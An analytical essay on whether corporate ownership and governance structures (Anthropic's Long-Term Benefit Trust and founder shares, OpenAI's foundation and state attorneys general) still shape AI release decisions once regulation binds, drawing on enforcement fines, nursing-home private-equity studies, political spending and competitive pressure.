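Anthropic used to be easier to classify as a mission-bound company. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, describes two centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds a single share that elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold another single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

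The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote, whereas Zuckerberg would lose votes by selling enough of his. If most of the founders can't agree, their controlling share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. That share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. So Anthropic is now mission-bound in the choice of most directors and founder-controlled in most other shareholder votes.

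The trust influences a release only indirectly. Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees choose directors, the directors supervise the managers, and the managers decide on the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit requirement for managers to leave such decisions to the board.

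Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The story also reports that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

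The trust's right to fill four of the seven board seats gives it a majority only when all four are filled. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) found in early October that one of the four was vacant. The other six seats were evenly split between the trust's choices and everyone else's, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. At that point the trust's directors could not have outvoted management's side on a contested release.

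Critics have long doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could survive a serious fight with people with money at stake. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust agreement might leave the trust weak even if the people who wrote it meant well. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The post by loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

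The listing seems to have moved power from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' special shares vote only on certain matters, but employees appear to have some say in protecting the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its trustees include a former Federal Reserve chairman, a global health executive and the head of a national security think tank, who may struggle to evaluate an AI model even if they are good at evaluating a chief executive.

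The public-benefit duty is an even weaker check. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, experts say the company has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance interests as the duty requires, so someone harmed by a model can't use it to sue. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

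Anthropic has held models back, most recently when it delayed pretraining in November 2026. But Dario Amodei announced that delay as the company's decision, and nothing public suggests that the trust or its directors forced it.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

On paper, **OpenAI** has the strongest internal check of the four. Its foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough, after advice from an internal group.

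The committee's power predates the current structure. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a board committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. In October 2025, California and Delaware gained a way to enforce the arrangement. OpenAI needed their attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring, and it made 20 concessions to them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, considers the most important concession to be that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions.

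According to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, members of the nonprofit's board report to the two state attorneys general twice a year, and senior people from the company do so every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before anything restricts its governance rights, and the attorneys general can go to court in a dispute. So the states already regulate safety at OpenAI through its corporate form, by making the company keep a particular set of people in charge. The law would achieve little here if the foundation's directors were unwilling to use their power, whereas the premise that corporate form matters less once regulation binds treats law and ownership as substitutes.

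Many of those directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a partial remedy, which gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, already met this condition. The second such director seems to be Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

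According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general may not last either. A commentator in the Fortune article would not be surprised if the company asked to have them relaxed if they hindered a share listing.

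The nonprofit's directors used their greatest power once, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so this wasn't a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model. But it suggests that the power to dismiss a chief executive is of limited use when employees and investors would leave with him.

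OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but that was reportedly the company's own choice. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". That standard is useful but demanding, because a committee might privately persuade managers to change their plans, or managers might never propose a release they expect it to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore also count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. None of the four companies publishes that number.

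### Enforcement

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it:

expected penalty = chance of a fine × size of the fine

Suppose a large company would earn an extra $20 million by releasing a model before finishing a required test. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the company would profit from the early release even if a fine were certain. Whether it obeys depends on its managers' consciences, its fear of bad publicity and whoever can overrule the managers.

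The EU's maximum fine for the same company is $600 million. Skipping the test stops being profitable once the chance of a maximum fine exceeds about 3.3%. A profit-seeking founder and a public-spirited trust might well then make the same decision. This is the best evidence for the premise in any law now in force, but the fine deters companies only if they believe the Commission will impose it. By early December, the Commission had not publicly fined anyone under these rules.

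Banking shows why a regulator's formal powers aren't enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after the American regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft. AI regulators depend on developers in a similar way, because most of the evidence about an unreleased model comes from the company that built it.

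### Ownership in a regulated industry

American nursing homes offer a test of whether companies under the same rules behave alike. The government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue through Medicare and Medicaid, sets care standards and publishes quality ratings. If regulation made ownership irrelevant, a change of owner should have had little effect on patients.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied what happened when private-equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, took over nursing homes. Their data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes and 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients from 2000 to 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of the homes. The study measured deaths during the stay and the following 90 days.

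A simple comparison of death rates would mislead for two reasons. Buyers don't choose homes at random, so the researchers compared each home with itself before and after the purchase, and with trends in the same local market. Homes also took in healthier people after a buyout, which the researchers accounted for by using distance. People strongly prefer a home close to where they live, and how near they live to a private-equity home should have little to do with how ill they are. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect on patients who went to such a home because it was closer.

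The death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average rate, without the distance correction and by 11% with it. The first estimate implies an average of roughly 15 deaths per 100 patients, so an 11% increase means between one and two more deaths per 100. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase and 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

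Other measures help explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Ratings and compliance with care standards fell. Homes also added registered nurses, and their sickest patients did not seem to get worse care. The patients harmed were lower-risk ones, who depend more on assistants. So the owners cut back where the rules and payments allowed it.

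The study covers only short-stay Medicare patients, and its result may not apply to all nursing homes because private-equity firms tended to buy larger, urban ones. Every home in the sample was for-profit, so the study compares one kind of profit-seeking owner with another and provides little evidence about trusts and foundations. A 2009 review in the British Medical Journal by Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues offers a closer comparison. Of 82 studies comparing nonprofit with for-profit nursing homes, 40 found significantly better care in the nonprofit ones, three found the opposite, and the rest had mixed results. In many of those studies, the two kinds of home may have had different patients.

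Some studies of private equity did not find consistent harm. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, a 2019 study by Huang and Bowblis followed long-stay residents after private-equity firms bought five chains in Ohio. It used a similar distance method and found little evidence that quality declined. The study was much smaller and did not examine deaths, so it doesn't overturn the national result, but it is a reason not to assume that a profit-seeking buyer always lowers quality. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private-equity owners increased nurse availability where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less.

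That last finding may not carry over to AI. Families can visit a nursing home and count the staff. A customer choosing between two chatbots can see which one writes better code, but not which company tested for longer or contained its agents properly, so competition rewards better code. On the other hand, private-equity firms burden nursing homes with debt (interest payments more than tripled after the buyouts), and AI companies' owners don't generally operate that way. The nursing-home evidence is good reason to reject the claim that equal rules produce equal conduct, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be among AI developers.

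Gupta and colleagues also suggest that nursing homes owned by private equity would behave better if government payments rewarded what patients and taxpayers want. This supports the premise slightly, because it implies that better rules can reduce the effect of ownership even when they don't eliminate it.

### Who writes the rules

AI companies already write some of the rules that bind them, because the state laws enforce safety frameworks that developers draft themselves. They also spend heavily to influence the other rules. American law lets companies and rich individuals give unlimited sums to super PACs, which campaign in elections without coordinating with candidates.

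Leading the Future, a super PAC that prefers a single national framework to state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. One of the PAC's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections that year through its own groups. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

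Meta's $65 million in election spending is less than three hours of its 2025 revenue and 65 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. A company that spends that much on elections presumably cares more about what future laws will require than about the penalties in current ones.

Corporate form can also affect the regulation itself, because whoever controls a company decides which laws it campaigns for. Meta's other shareholders could not have outvoted Zuckerberg over the spending, even together. Anthropic, which has a different structure, gave to the other side. Their structures probably explain only part of this difference, because the two companies also have different business interests, and stricter rules could benefit Anthropic by burdening smaller rivals. But if founder-controlled companies help keep the legal minimum low, their ownership will continue to affect safety after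 the rules bind, including at other companies.

Companies can spend money to influence the legal minimum, but they can't choose it. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and New York passed the RAISE Act despite the industry's opposition, though with much smaller fines than its sponsors wanted.

### When competition overrides form

A sceptic can reject the premise and still think ownership unimportant, arguing that competition overrides every structure. Plenty of evidence supports this. OpenAI's nonprofit board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter and had to reverse its dismissal of Altman within a week. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for an independent legal structure inside Google, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Elon Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation, but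 it had given up that status by May 2024.

The financial pressure is also growing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and one of his main conclusions from its filing was that the company would not slow down alone. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises an argument that fundraising and competitiveness already drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

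A month after that filing, Anthropic delayed pretraining by about six weeks, which is some evidence against the sceptic. A conventional company could have done the same, especially since the shares rose. But founders whom outside shareholders can't outvote could more safely try it before knowing how the market would react.

Four companies are too few to settle the question. Gupta and colleagues studied 1,674 changes of ownership, but each AI developer has its own structure, founders and business model, any of which might explain its conduct. For example, Meta publishes more weights than Anthropic, but it also makes most of its money from advertising, so it has less to lose by giving a model away.

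The sceptic's claim differs from the claim that regulation makes corporate form irrelevant. The table shows what would mainly determine whether a risky release goes ahead under each claim.

| | Before strict rules bind | After strict rules bind |
|---|---|---|
| **If competition overrides form** | Competition | The law |
| **If form withstands competition** | Owners and directors | The law, with owners and directors deciding how far to go beyond it |

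If the sceptic is right, efforts to improve trusts and foundations are largely wasted. Waiting for regulation also becomes more dangerous, because neither owners nor officials would restrain developers in the meantime. The sceptic's evidence therefore supports passing strict laws sooner, though it doesn't show that such laws are coming.

OpenAI's restructuring complicates both claims. Commercial pressure was eroding the nonprofit's control, and earlier proposals would have left it mainly giving out grants, according to Aprill. Two attorneys general then used their existing powers to preserve that control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but judged it a substantial improvement on the original plan. The mission-bound structure probably would not have lasted on its own, and it survived, at least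 in part, because a government could enforce it.
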